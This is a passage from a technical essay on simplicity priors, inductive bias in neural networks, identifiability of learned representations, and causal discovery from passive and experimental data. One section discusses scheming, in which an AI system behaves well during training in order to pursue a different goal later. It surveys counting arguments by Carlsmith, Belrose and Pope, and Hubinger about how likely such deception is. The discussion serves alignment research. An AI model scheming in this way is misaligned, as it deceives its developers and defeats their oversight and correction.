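Another objection is that the error bound assumes what it should justify. The bound is low only if the truth has a large prior weight, and Solomonoff simply assigned large weights to short programs. In *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016), Sterkenburg concludes that the supposed preference for simplicity is an assumption that the source is computable. The method eventually succeeds because every computable source has some positive weight, and many other weightings would have the same effect.

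A defender can correctly reply that everyone has to favour simplicity to some degree. The weights add up to at most 1, so no more than a million programs can each have a weight of a millionth or more, and all sufficiently long programs must have less. But this does not determine which million programs get the largest weights, and that choice still matters with any realistic amount of data.

### Fewer changes of mind

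Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, dismissed the textbook defences of simplicity as "wishful, circular, or irrelevant". He argued instead that a scientist who always prefers the simplest theory that still fits the data reaches the truth with the fewest changes of opinion, whether or not the truth is simple.

Suppose a physicist wants to know how many kinds of particle exist. The number is finite, but a new kind may turn up at any time. If there are three kinds and she always answers with the number found so far, she changes her answer at most three times. A colleague who has seen two kinds answers "five". If no more turn up, he must eventually switch to "two", or he would never reach the right answer when only two exist. A third kind may then appear, followed by a fourth and a fifth. In the worst case he makes every change she makes, plus the switch from "five"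 to "two".

Kelly compares this to directing a lost driver to the nearest motorway, which is good advice even if the motorway is in the opposite direction from the destination. Kelly and Conor Mayo-Wilson later extended the result to scientists who choose their answers partly at random.

The argument supports simplicity as a research policy, but it does not support any particular prediction. *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, a 2013 article, makes this objection. An engineer whose machine will fail if a third kind of particle exists gets no reassurance from the theorem, because it does not make it any more probable that there are only two kinds. The online notebook *Occam's Razor* also criticises how the proofs define "complexity" and "faster", though it describes the problem as solvable.

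### Why neural networks generalise at all

In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image-recognition networks on pictures with random labels. The networks learned these labels almost perfectly, although there was no rule to find. When trained on the correct labels, the same kinds of network also classified most new pictures correctly. This was puzzling because the usual guarantees of accuracy on new data rely on a model class too small to fit every set of labels. These networks could fit almost any labels on tens of thousands of pictures, so the limits of the class could not explain their success. Training them must have favoured some fitting functions over others.

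Chris Mingard and colleagues measured one such preference in 2025, in work that Sterkenburg discusses. They gave an untrained network random parameters and recorded which function of yes-or-no inputs it computed. They estimated each function's complexity, K, with a standard compression algorithm that looks for repeated patterns. The probability of a function fell roughly as 2^(−K), so random parameters favoured simple functions exponentially. Changing how they drew the parameters made little difference. By comparison, a uniform draw from the 2¹²⁸ functions of seven yes-or-no inputs would practically never produce a function as simple as "always no".

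Sterkenburg warns against treating this result as evidence that networks approximate Solomonoff's ideal. Every prediction method favours whatever is short in some code, and this compression algorithm is only one of many such codes. The experiment identifies an inductive bias, but researchers still have to find out which kinds of data it suits.

Training also affects how strong the preference is. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, explain this with a theory in which a simple solution is one that tolerates many small changes to the network's parameters. A Bayesian learner with n examples prefers a simple solution to a more accurate, complex one as long as

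n / ln n < (difference in complexity) / (difference in average loss),

where loss is a logarithmic measure of error. If the differences are 10 and 0.01, the simple solution wins until there are about 9,100 examples. Networks do not learn by Bayesian updating, but Liam Carroll and colleagues observed a similar sequence in 2025 in transformers that learned to solve regression problems. Training first approached a simple solution that worked on new problems, then moved to a more complex one that had memorised the training problems.

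In *Inductive biases stick around*, Evan Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2019) suggested that larger networks generalise better because they find simpler functions. He argued partly that if two models fit equally well, Occam's razor implies that the one that generalises better is simpler. This may be right, but the argument assumes the razor, so it cannot also be evidence for it. A commenter objected that "simple" can mean either smooth or short to describe. A tall square wave has a short description but is not smooth. Penalising large parameters makes a network smoother without shortening its description, while rounding the parameters shortens the description without making the network smoother.

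### When the simplest fitting rule is wrong

Yang and colleagues use strings of 0s and 1s to illustrate how simplicity can mislead. The true rule accepts a block of 0s followed by an equally long block of 1s. Among strings of up to four digits, only 01 and 0011 qualify, so the rule "accept 01 and 0011 and nothing else" also fits every string up to that length. This rule may well be shorter than one that compares the lengths of two blocks. If it is, a learner that picks the shortest fitting rule will wrongly reject 000111.

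The researchers studied this problem using networks that evaluated expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring that gives 16, whose last digit is 6, and adding 1 gives 7. One type of network wrote all its steps in a single sequence and could read everything it had written. The other, a *recursive* model, started a new sequence for each subproblem and passed back only the answer. Both used the same six-layer transformer architecture.

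Yang and colleagues proved that the first type can imitate the recursive rule with a description that is longer by only a constant factor plus a fixed overhead. Its model class therefore contains the right rule, and its guarantee on the training distribution is nearly as good. In the experiments, both types became almost perfect on new expressions from the same source once trained on enough examples.

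The researchers then added shortcuts to the training data. In one case, a value from deep inside the calculation always equalled the final answer, so a network could copy it instead of finishing the calculation. The recursive model had no access to that value when it produced the final answer. The table shows the results for three of the six cases when the researchers changed the data so that the shortcut no longer worked.

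| Planted shortcut | Recursive model correct | Single-sequence model correct | Single-sequence model followed the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a value from deep in the calculation | 87.3% | 7.0% | 92.7% |
| Use a hidden intermediate number | 86.0% | 0.3% | 99.3% |
| Use the position of the answer in the sequence | 99.7% | 9.7% | 90.3% |

The single-sequence networks had scored at least 99.7% on the training distribution in every case, so they had not failed to learn. Most of their mistakes were the ones the shortcut would produce. The experiment supports the simplicity explanation but does not prove it, because it did not measure the description length of what the networks learned. The recursive model did better because its designers had given it a stronger inductive bias by hiding irrelevant text, which works only if they know which text is irrelevant.

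### Counting the goals that fit

Some AI safety researchers worry about *scheming*, in which an AI system behaves well during training only because this helps it pursue some other goal later. One argument is that training will probably produce a schemer because there are more ways to be one. A system that honestly does what its developers want must have fairly specific goals, while a schemer could have almost any goal, since nearly all of them give it a reason to behave well until training ends. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out this argument in a 2023 report but did not endorse its strict form. He gave more weight to a looser version, in which the many ways to become a schemer make the possibility worth taking seriously unless something in training works against it.

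Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. They considered a network that had learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999 to the power 99,999,008 functions fit the examples. Nearly all of these functions give the wrong sum for almost every other pair, yet the network gave correct answers to new problems.

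Networks can also learn the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained image classifiers that were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new pictures. Ordinary training avoids such solutions, so Belrose and Pope concluded that counting functions ignores inductive bias and predicts nothing. Giving all possibilities equal weight is also arbitrary, because the answer depends on how one divides them up. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

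Hubinger answered that they should have counted programs, or settings of a network's parameters, because many of these compute the same function. Suppose a program has room for 1,000 bits, the general rule for addition needs 300, and a table of the training answers needs 900. The rule leaves 700 bits free for instructions that make no difference, so 2⁷⁰⁰ programs implement it. The table leaves only 100 bits free, so at most 2¹⁰⁰ programs memorise the answers, however varied their behaviour on new problems. This count correctly predicts generalisation. By the same count, schemers would outnumber honest systems only if they needed fewer bits.

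Belrose and Pope doubted that reasoning about programs carries over to neural networks, and Hubinger agreed that he had no proof that deception is likely. Other critics observed that job applicants and politicians often misrepresent their motives under selection pressure, which is a reason to consider scheming even without a counting argument.

The comparison with addition is also imperfect because new addition problems from the same source reveal whether a network has memorised its examples, whereas an honest system and a schemer may behave identically on every case from the training distribution. Good results on those cases therefore do not distinguish the two. Yang and colleagues' networks generalised almost perfectly to new cases of the familiar kind and still followed the wrong rule elsewhere, though they did so by copying a convenient number, which is very different from concealing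 a goal.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues raise a concern that does not depend on counting goals. Human values may need many rules and exceptions, so training could favour a simpler approximation for a time, even if the data would eventually single out the intended behaviour. They present this as a theoretical possibility. How likely it is depends on the biases of actual training methods, which researchers have to measure.

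### What people want and how they go wrong

In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a result about learning a person's preferences from behaviour. They described a person by a *reward function* R, which expresses what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns wants into actions and includes any errors of reasoning. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R). Even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, at least three absurd explanations fit perfectly:

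- The person is completely rational and wants to do exactly what they do.
- The person wants the opposite and always chooses the worst available action.
- The person wants nothing and merely follows π.

Someone who keeps losing at chess may therefore be a poor player who wants to win, or an excellent player who wants to lose. Simplicity does not rule out the absurd explanations. Any pair of p and R that fits can be turned into a program for π by adding a few instructions that apply p to R, and a program for π can be turned into any of the absurd pairs by adding a few instructions. Each absurd pair is therefore at most a constant number of bits longer than the simplest pair that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann also argued, less formally, that the true pair is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it contains information about which actions are mistakes, which π alone does not. They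 concluded that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, such as which kinds of behaviour count as errors, and cannot get these from behaviour alone.

Daniel Kokotajlo replied in 2019 that simplicity might be enough. The theorem leaves open whether the true pair is the shortest, and if human brains contain something like wants and a planner, the shortest program for human behaviour may contain them too. An argument similar to the theorem's would also seem to show that simplicity cannot separate the laws of physics from the initial state of the universe, yet physicists appear to do this. The reply is fair, but it gives little assurance that the shortest pair is the true one. Reversing the signs of both the wants and the planner takes only a few instructions, so the true pair can be at most slightly shorter than its opposite, and a different programming language could make the opposite pair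 shorter.

Another response is to accept the theorem and supply the missing assumptions. In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases of simulated agents by assuming either that the agents were nearly rational or that the researchers already knew what the agents wanted in some tasks. Asking real people which of their choices they regret is the obvious way to get such knowledge about them, but their answers are also behaviour, and the three absurd explanations fit the answers too.

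## What unlimited observation can and cannot identify

A person's wants and errors cannot be identified from behaviour, in the same sense that m₁ and m₂ cannot be identified from points on the two-slope line. Statisticians have a formal definition of non-identifiability that covers both cases.

### Identifiability and equivalence classes

Suppose the models in a class differ only in the values of some adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. Let θ be one complete setting of the parameters and P_θ the distribution of observations it produces. The class is *identifiable* if two different settings never produce the same distribution:

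P_θ = P_θ′ implies θ = θ′.

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, illustrate the definition with two descriptions of a coin. The first has one parameter, the probability of heads. Unlimited tosses would determine it, so this class is identifiable. In the second, a computer draws a number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is positive. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives 69% heads, and so does a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 20. A better statistical method could not recover μ and σ separately, because identifiability is a property of the model class.

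The strict definition is often stronger than necessary. A class is identifiable *up to an equivalence class* if any two settings that produce the same distribution are equivalent in a sense fixed in advance. The simulated coin is identifiable up to multiplying μ and σ by the same positive number. The observations determine what all equivalent settings share, which for the coin is the ratio μ/σ.

Neural networks need this weaker definition. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, point out that swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not what the network computes. The neurons in a layer of 100 can be arranged in about 10¹⁵⁸ orders, and no one using the network has a reason to prefer one. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of colour, which one can record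 as amounts of red, green and blue or as hue, saturation and brightness. Either description converts into the other. With the wants and errors, the differences within an equivalence class do matter, because one class contains both a chess player who wants to win and one who wants to lose.

### Separating mixed signals

Suppose two people talk at once and two microphones each record a mixture of their voices. In the simplest description,

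x = As,

where s is the list of sources (the voices), x the list of recordings, and A a table of numbers giving how strongly each microphone picks up each source. The investigator has only x and wants both A and s. Neuroscientists face the same problem when each sensor on the scalp picks up activity from several parts of the brain.

Assume that the sources are independent, and that the true mixing is

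x₁ = s₁ + s₂
x₂ = s₁ − s₂.

If both sources are Gaussian (their values follow a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1, then x₁ and x₂ are also Gaussian, each with variance 2, and they are independent of each other. The recordings would have exactly the same distribution if each microphone picked up only its own source, amplified by √2, so even unlimited recording cannot establish whether the microphones mix the voices at all.

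This happens because the probability density of n such sources is proportional to

exp(−(s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)/2),

which depends only on the distance of the point (s₁, …, sₙ) from zero. A rotation R leaves that distance alone, so the rotated sources Rs have the same distribution as s. If Rᵀ is the reverse rotation, then As = (ARᵀ)(Rs), so the table ARᵀ with the rotated sources fits as well as A with the original ones. Counting gives the same verdict. The variances and covariances of the recordings determine a Gaussian distribution with mean 0, and ten recordings have only 55 of these, while A has 100 entries.

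If each source is instead +1 or −1 with equal probability, the recordings (x₁, x₂) are (2, 0), (0, 2), (0, −2) or (−2, 0). They are still uncorrelated but no longer independent, because x₂ must be 0 whenever x₁ is 2. The investigator can therefore reject the idea that each microphone records its own independent source.

Pierre Comon proved the general result in 1994. It requires that the sources be independent and that at most one be Gaussian, as *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) states. The proof uses the fact, known since the 1950s, that if two mixtures of independent sources are independent of each other, every source that occurs in both is Gaussian. Without Gaussian sources, a set of independent components must therefore consist of the unmixed sources.

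*Independent component analysis* (ICA) is based on this result. A sum of independent quantities tends to be closer to a Gaussian, or bell curve, than the quantities themselves, so ICA searches for the combinations of recordings that are least Gaussian. For quantities with mean 0 and variance 1, one measure is the average fourth power, which is 3 for a Gaussian. It is 2 for an equal mixture of the two ±1 sources and 1 for each source alone, so moving away from the Gaussian value leads the search towards the sources.

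ICA cannot determine the order of the sources, their scale or their sign. Doubling a source and halving its column in A leaves the recordings unchanged. These ambiguities don't matter to someone who wants to hear the two speakers separately.

### When the mixing is not linear

If the recordings are x = f(s), where f is an arbitrary smooth and reversible function, non-Gaussian sources no longer help to identify s. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka (2023) explain why in *Nonlinear independent component analysis for principled disentanglement in unsupervised deep learning*, using a construction that goes back to Georges Darmois in the 1950s.

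We can convert people's heights and weights into two independent components. The first is a person's height percentile in the population, and the second is their weight percentile among people of exactly the same height. The second component is spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, so it is independent of the first. Together, the two components determine the person's height and weight. Starting with weight instead gives a different pair of independent components that also determines both measurements. This method works for any two continuous measurements, whatever produced them, so finding independent components is not evidence that they are the true sources.

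*On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) describes a second construction, which uses the rotation again. It applies a separate nonlinear function to each source to turn its distribution into a bell curve, rotates the transformed sources, and then applies the inverse of each function. The result has the same distribution as the original sources.

The usual remedy is to observe something more. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) assumes that the investigator also sees a variable that affects the sources, such as the time, a class label or an experimental condition, and that the sources are independent once its value is fixed. According to *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026), if the sources' distributions vary enough with this variable, the sources are identifiable up to their order and a separate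 transformation of each one.

The extra variable helps because the same set of components must now be independent under every condition. For example, weight percentiles calculated from people born in the 1950s are independent of height in that group, but generally not among people born in the 1990s. One method, *time-contrastive learning*, cuts a recording into segments and trains a network to tell which segment each data point came from. To do this well, the network has to learn how the sources' distributions change over time.

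### Learning separate factors from pictures

Machine learning researchers met the same obstacle when they tried to achieve *disentanglement*, in which a network learns from unlabelled pictures to record an object's position, size and colour as separate numbers. In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues showed that this is impossible in general without inductive biases. In their large experiment, according to Hyvärinen and colleagues, the results of the proposed methods varied substantially with the settings and the random seed. Many of those methods assumed Gaussian hidden variables, so they would have had the rotation problem even with linear mixing.

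Some later researchers therefore added information about time or labels, while others assumed that each observed quantity depends on only a few hidden variables. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) shows that weaker assumptions still guarantee partial information about the hidden variables. If the pattern of dependence is diverse enough, all of them can be recovered, each up to its own transformation.

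In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) instead restrict the mixing, assuming that the process that turns factors into pictures roughly preserves distances. For example, moving a white square a small step across a black background changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is, so equal steps in position make equal changes in the picture. Changing the square's size is less regular, because a larger square gains more pixels for the same increase in side length, but the distortion is bounded if the range of sizes and positions is limited.

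Suppose a network compresses each picture to a few numbers and reconstructs it perfectly from them. If the reconstruction also preserves distances, the distance between any two pictures is the same in the learned numbers as in the true factors. The learned numbers can then differ from the true factors only by a rotation, a reflection or a shift. If the factors are independent and not Gaussian, independent component analysis (ICA) can undo the rotation.

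Nelson and colleagues tested this on four sets of images, scoring how far each learned number tracked only one factor. Adding ICA to a plain network raised the average score from 0.39 to 0.65, while the best specialised method scored 0.59. A single factor still tended to be spread across several learned numbers, and a specialised method did better on a measure of this spread. The researchers used the true factors to choose training settings, as an earlier comparison had, so the scores show the best case for each method, not what a user without labels should expect.

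### Networks that predict with inner products

Many classifiers and most language models make their predictions in the same way. The network turns the input x into a list of M numbers, f(x), called its *representation*. Each possible label y has its own list of M numbers, g(y). The network multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives the inner product f(x)·g(y). It then converts these scores into probabilities:

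p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all labels y′. In a language model, x is the text so far and y is a possible next token (a word or part of a word).

The predictions cannot determine f and g completely. Doubling the first number in every f(x) and halving it in every g(y) leaves all the inner products unchanged, and an adjustment of g can likewise cancel any other invertible linear map applied to f. Roeder, Metz and Kingma proved that, under a condition called *diversity*, this is the only freedom left. The proof compares two networks, (f, g) and (f′, g′), that give exactly the same probabilities for every input and label:

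1. Divide the probability of label a by that of label b. The sum in the denominator cancels. Taking logarithms leaves (g(a) − g(b))·f(x) in the first network and (g′(a) − g′(b))·f′(x) in the second, and these must be equal.
2. Do the same for M pairs of labels. Write the M differences between label vectors as the columns of a table L for the first network and L′ for the second. The M equations together are Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), where ᵀ swaps a table's rows and columns.
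3. The diversity condition is that one can choose the pairs so that L and L′ are both invertible. This means that the differences point in M independent directions, so the M equations determine all M numbers.
4. Inverting Lᵀ gives f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀf′(x). The table (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ contains only label vectors, so the same linear map connects the two representations for every input.

Diversity needs at least M + 1 labels for a representation of M numbers, because M + 1 vectors have only M independent differences. Language models easily have enough. The smallest GPT-2 model, for example, has representations of 768 numbers and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A classifier with ten classes and representations of 64 numbers has too few labels, since it would need at least 65.

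Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, worked out what can still be identified when diversity fails. Suppose each representation has three numbers, but all the differences between label vectors lie in a plane. Moving f(x) at right angles to that plane changes no prediction, so two networks with equal predictions can differ in any way along that direction. The parts of their representations that do affect the predictions are still linear maps of each other, even if the two networks' representations have different lengths.

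An invertible linear map can change lengths, angles and the meaning of each individual number, so the predictions don't determine what any single entry of f(x) means. But the map keeps parallel lines parallel, and if a flat boundary separates two groups of points before the map, a flat boundary also separates them afterwards. Researchers have found that the step from "easy" to "easiest" in a language model's representation is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Under diversity, if this is true of one network, it is true of every network with the same predictions and representations of the same length. Marconato and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, several properties of this kind hold either in all networks with the same predictions or in none. Without diversity, some of these parallels can be lost.

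Roeder and colleagues also compared four published versions of GPT-2. The models' last-layer representations, which the theorem covers, were closer to linear maps of each other than those in three earlier layers. This is encouraging but doesn't test the theorem directly, because the four versions differ in size and do not make identical predictions.

### Nearly equal predictions

An identifiability theorem guarantees a unique answer when the distribution of the observations is known exactly. But a finite sample determines that distribution only approximately, and two separately trained networks practically never make exactly the same predictions. To be useful with finite data, the theorem also needs something like Hadamard's stability condition, so that nearly identical distributions give nearly identical answers.

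In ICA, stability declines gradually as a source gets closer to Gaussian. Suppose a source's average fourth power is 3.01, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. Comon's theorem still applies, so unlimited data would identify the source. But the average fourth power of n readings has a random error of about 9.8/√n, so even with a million readings the error is about as large as the 0.01 difference that ICA has to detect.

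Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, found a more drastic failure in networks that predict with inner products. They measured the difference between two networks' predictions by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

Σ p(y | x) ln(p(y | x) / p′(y | x)),

summed over the labels and averaged over the inputs. It is zero only if the predictions are equal, and the usual training of classifiers and language models amounts to reducing the KL divergence between the data and the network. Nielsen and colleagues proved that two networks can have a KL divergence as small as one likes while their representations stay far from being linear maps of each other.

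The construction is easiest to picture when each representation consists of two numbers. Each label's vector is then an arrow from the centre of a circle to its edge, and the representations of pictures with that label form a cluster near the arrow. In the second network, the arrows are arranged differently around the circle, and each cluster moves with its arrow. Trucks might lie between cars and ships in the first network and between cars and horses in the second. For some rearrangements, no linear map turns one set of clusters into the other.

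Lengthening all the arrows while leaving the clusters where they are makes both networks more certain of the same correct labels, so their predictions converge. In a simulation, raising the length from 3 to 18 cut the KL divergence between their predictions from 0.89 to 0.0001. But the linear similarity of their representations never rose above 0.001, on a scale where 1 means they are exact linear maps of each other.

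The networks still disagree about very small probabilities. Suppose both are almost certain that a picture shows a truck, but one gives "ship" a probability of one in a thousand and "horse" one in a million, while the other reverses them. The KL divergence for this picture is about 0.007. If the two small probabilities are instead one in a million and one in a trillion, it falls to about 0.000014, although the logarithms of the probabilities now differ by twice as much. The KL divergence weights each difference in logarithms by the label's probability, so unlikely labels contribute almost nothing to it. The identifiability proof uses the logarithms without these weights.

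Something similar can happen in ordinary training. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, and limited each picture's representation to two numbers. In one training run, the truck cluster lay between "automobile" and "ship", and in another between "automobile" and "horse". The two networks had almost the same error measure on new pictures (1.19 and 1.18), but the linear similarity of their representations was only 0.55. This experiment shows that equally good networks can arrange the classes differently, but the KL divergence between the two networks' predictions was about 1.1, so the predictions were far from equal. The evidence that the arrangements can differ even when predictions are nearly equal comes from the theorem and the simulation.

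### Distances that control the representation

The same paper defines a stricter distance, based on how much the differences between the two networks' log-probabilities vary across inputs and labels, after suitable rescaling. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε. In the simulation with the lengthening arrows, this distance stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence fell sharply, so unlike the KL divergence, it detects the rearrangement.

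The guarantee is weak in practice. It is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two-dimensional representations and about 0.0007 for 768-dimensional ones. The distance between the two CIFAR-10 networks was 1.55, above both thresholds. In experiments on artificial data, though, wider networks were closer to one another by this measure and had more similar representations, even where the bound gave no guarantee.

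Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use a simpler measure. A *logit* is the score f(x)·g(y) before the network converts it into a probability, shifted so that the scores for each input average zero. The *logit distance* d is the root-mean-square difference between two networks' lists of logits. The linear similarity of their representations is then at least

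1 − d²/(Mv),

where v is the variance of one network's logits in the weakest of the M directions in which they vary. A small v makes the bound useless, much as a weak direction magnified errors in the ill-conditioned equations.

They also proved that a small KL divergence does imply a small logit distance if no label's probability ever falls below some floor τ. The bound is

d² ≤ (4(ln τ)²/τ) × KL divergence.

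With 50,000 tokens, the floor is at most 1/50,000 because the probabilities add up to 1, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 23 million. Even a KL divergence of 0.0001 would guarantee only that d² is below about 2,300.

The choice of distance matters for *distillation*, in which engineers train a "student" network to imitate a "teacher". Nielsen and colleagues trained teachers on pictures of birds from 33 classes, and also taught them attributes such as crest colour. They then trained students to match either the teacher's probabilities, using KL divergence, or its logits. The table shows how often each network identified the class correctly, and how often a linear classifier correctly predicted the attribute from the network's representation.

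| Network | Class correct | Attribute correct |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 93% | 6% |
| Student trained on squared logit differences | 92% | 72% |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 92% | 75% |

Guessing the attribute would succeed about 3% of the time, so the student trained on KL divergence had lost nearly all the linearly decodable information about it, even though it identified the birds slightly more accurately than its teacher. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the distance, because the students trained on logits also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence. Matching logits can also make the student learn noise if the teacher's scores for unlikely labels are mostly noise.

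### Earlier layers

All these theorems concern the last representation before the prediction. Nelson and colleagues extended the theory to earlier layers with the argument they used for pictures. Suppose two training runs produce networks that compute the same outputs. If the part of each network after a given layer preserved distances exactly, any two inputs would be equally far apart at that layer in both networks. One network's representation would then be a rotated, reflected or shifted copy of the other's.

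Real networks preserve distances only roughly. If the second half stretches or shrinks them locally by a factor of at most 1 + L, the two representations match to within an error proportional to √(2L + L²). When L is small, halving the error means cutting L to about a quarter. This theorem provides a form of stability, since a little distortion causes only a limited mismatch, but it assumes unlimited data and perfect training. L is also difficult to measure in a large network. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, where the researchers could control the distortion, less distortion led to closer agreement.

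They also compared two training runs of Pythia-160M, a small language model. After the best linear map was used to align the two runs, their representations still differed on average by 13% of the full width of the representation space. The difference was 22% when the alignment could only reorder the numbers in each representation and change their signs.

Nelson and colleagues call agreement between runs *statistical identifiability*. They distinguish it from *structural identifiability*, which requires the representation to match the factors that produced the data. Two runs that both learn the height percentile and the weight-for-height percentile agree perfectly, but both may have missed those factors.

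Researchers can often use learning theory to calculate in advance how many examples are enough for prediction. Reizinger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that such finite-sample analysis was "almost entirely missing" from the theory of identifiable representations. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* is one recent attempt to provide it, for sources that vary with an observed extra variable.

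## Interventions and data from several environments

Suppose children who spend more time on violent video games are also more aggressive in the playground. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three possible explanations. The games may make children aggressive, aggressive children may seek out violent games, or a third factor, such as bullying or parental neglect, may cause both. All three predict the correlation, so observing more children would only give a more precise estimate of it. A school thinking of banning the games needs to know which explanation is right.

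### Graphs that passive data cannot separate

Researchers draw such explanations as *causal graphs*. An arrow from X to Y means that X directly influences Y. The arrows never form a loop, so no variable causes itself, even indirectly. Let X be game time, Y lost sleep and Z aggression. Four graphs link Y to both of the others without linking X and Z directly:

- X → Y → Z: games cost children sleep, and lost sleep makes them aggressive.
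- X ← Y ← Z: aggression costs children sleep, and those who sleep badly play more.
- X ← Y → Z: lost sleep leads both to more play and to aggression.
- X → Y ← Z: games and aggression both cost children sleep.

In the two chains and the fork X ← Y → Z, game time and aggression are correlated, but they are independent among children who sleep equally well. No amount of passive data on these three variables can distinguish the three graphs. Under the chain X → Y → Z, the probability of any combination of values is P(x)P(y|x)P(z|y). Since P(x)P(y|x) and P(y)P(x|y) both equal P(x, y), this equals P(y)P(x|y)P(z|y), the formula for the fork. Replacing P(y)P(z|y) with P(z)P(y|z) then gives P(z)P(y|z)P(x|y), the formula for the reversed chain.

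The graph X → Y ← Z, called a *collider*, implies the opposite pattern. Suppose half of all children play games at night and half are aggressive, independently of each other, and a child loses sleep if either is true. Among the children who lose sleep, all of those who don't play are aggressive, but only half of those who play are. Game time and aggression are therefore independent overall but dependent among children who lose sleep.

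Graphs that imply the same independences are called *Markov equivalent*. Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl proved in 1990 that two graphs are Markov equivalent exactly when they have arrows between the same pairs of variables, in either direction, and the same *unshielded colliders*. An unshielded collider is a pattern X → Y ← Z with no arrow between X and Z. By this rule, the 25 possible graphs on three variables fall into 11 classes. The largest class contains the six graphs that link every pair, which imply no independences.

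Inferring a graph from independences requires several assumptions. There must be no hidden common causes. Sample selection must not create dependences, as it would if researchers studied only children from a sleep clinic. The data must also satisfy *faithfulness*, which means that every independence follows from the graph rather than from a coincidence. Suppose each hour of game time directly raises a child's aggression score by 2, but also adds one point of tiredness, which lowers the score by 2. The two effects cancel, so game time and aggression are independent overall but dependent among equally tired children. A researcher who assumed faithfulness would infer a collider and wrongly conclude that aggression causes tiredness.

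### What an experiment adds

Now suppose researchers control how much children sleep by assigning bedtimes at random. Nothing else then influences Y, so the experiment removes every arrow into Y and leaves the other arrows as they were. The four graphs predict different results:

| Graph | Arrows left | Does game time (X) respond? | Does aggression (Z) respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | Y → Z | No | Yes |
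| X ← Y ← Z | X ← Y | Yes | No |
| X ← Y → Z | X ← Y → Z | Yes | Yes |
| X → Y ← Z | None | No | No |

If the researchers assigned game time instead, neither sleep nor aggression would respond in the fork or the reversed chain, so the experiment could not distinguish these two models. Randomising a variable shows what it influences, but it also overrides the variable's usual causes, so the experiment can't identify them. This protects against hidden common causes, because bullying can't affect how much a child plays if a coin toss decides it.

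Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, calculated how many experiments are enough to identify any causal graph on N variables, assuming faithfulness and no hidden common causes, selection effects or feedback. If each experiment randomises one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough, and in the worst case fewer are not enough for any strategy. If each experiment can randomise any number of variables independently, about log₂N + 1 are enough.

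Fewer experiments are enough because one experiment can test many pairs of variables. Each pair needs one experiment that randomises exactly one of the two variables, and another that randomises neither or only the other one. With eight variables, researchers can number the variables in binary from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomises the four variables whose first digit is 1, the second those whose second digit is 1, and the third those whose third digit is 1. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment randomises just one of the pair. These three experiments and one round of passive observation identify the graph, compared with seven experiments on single variables. For 1,024 variables, ten experiments and one round of passive observation are enough, compared with 1,023 experiments on single variables.

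Practical limits on how many variables can be randomised at once increase the number of experiments needed. If each experiment can randomise at most 8 of 64 variables, the formula gives 19 experiments, compared with 7 if there is no limit and 63 if each can randomise only one. These figures are for the worst case, a graph that links every pair of variables and so has no unshielded colliders to show the direction of any link. They also assume that each experiment has enough data to detect every independence.

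### Assumptions that can replace an experiment

Passive data can sometimes determine an arrow's direction if researchers assume something about the form of the influence. Suppose Y = X + N, where X and the noise N are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The best linear prediction of X from Y is Y/2. Its error is zero when Y is 2 or −2, but +1 or −1 when Y is 0. Since the size of the error depends on Y, X cannot be a multiple of Y plus independent noise. If influences are linear with independent noise, the arrow must therefore run from X to Y.

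With Gaussian X and N, the errors would be independent in both directions and the tie would remain, as it did for mixed signals. Nonlinear influences can break the tie even then. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) cites results showing that, under certain conditions, the graph can be identified when each variable is a function of its causes plus Gaussian noise. But such a method relies on an assumption about noise instead of an experiment, and it may give the wrong direction if the true influence has a different form.

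### Relations that stay the same everywhere

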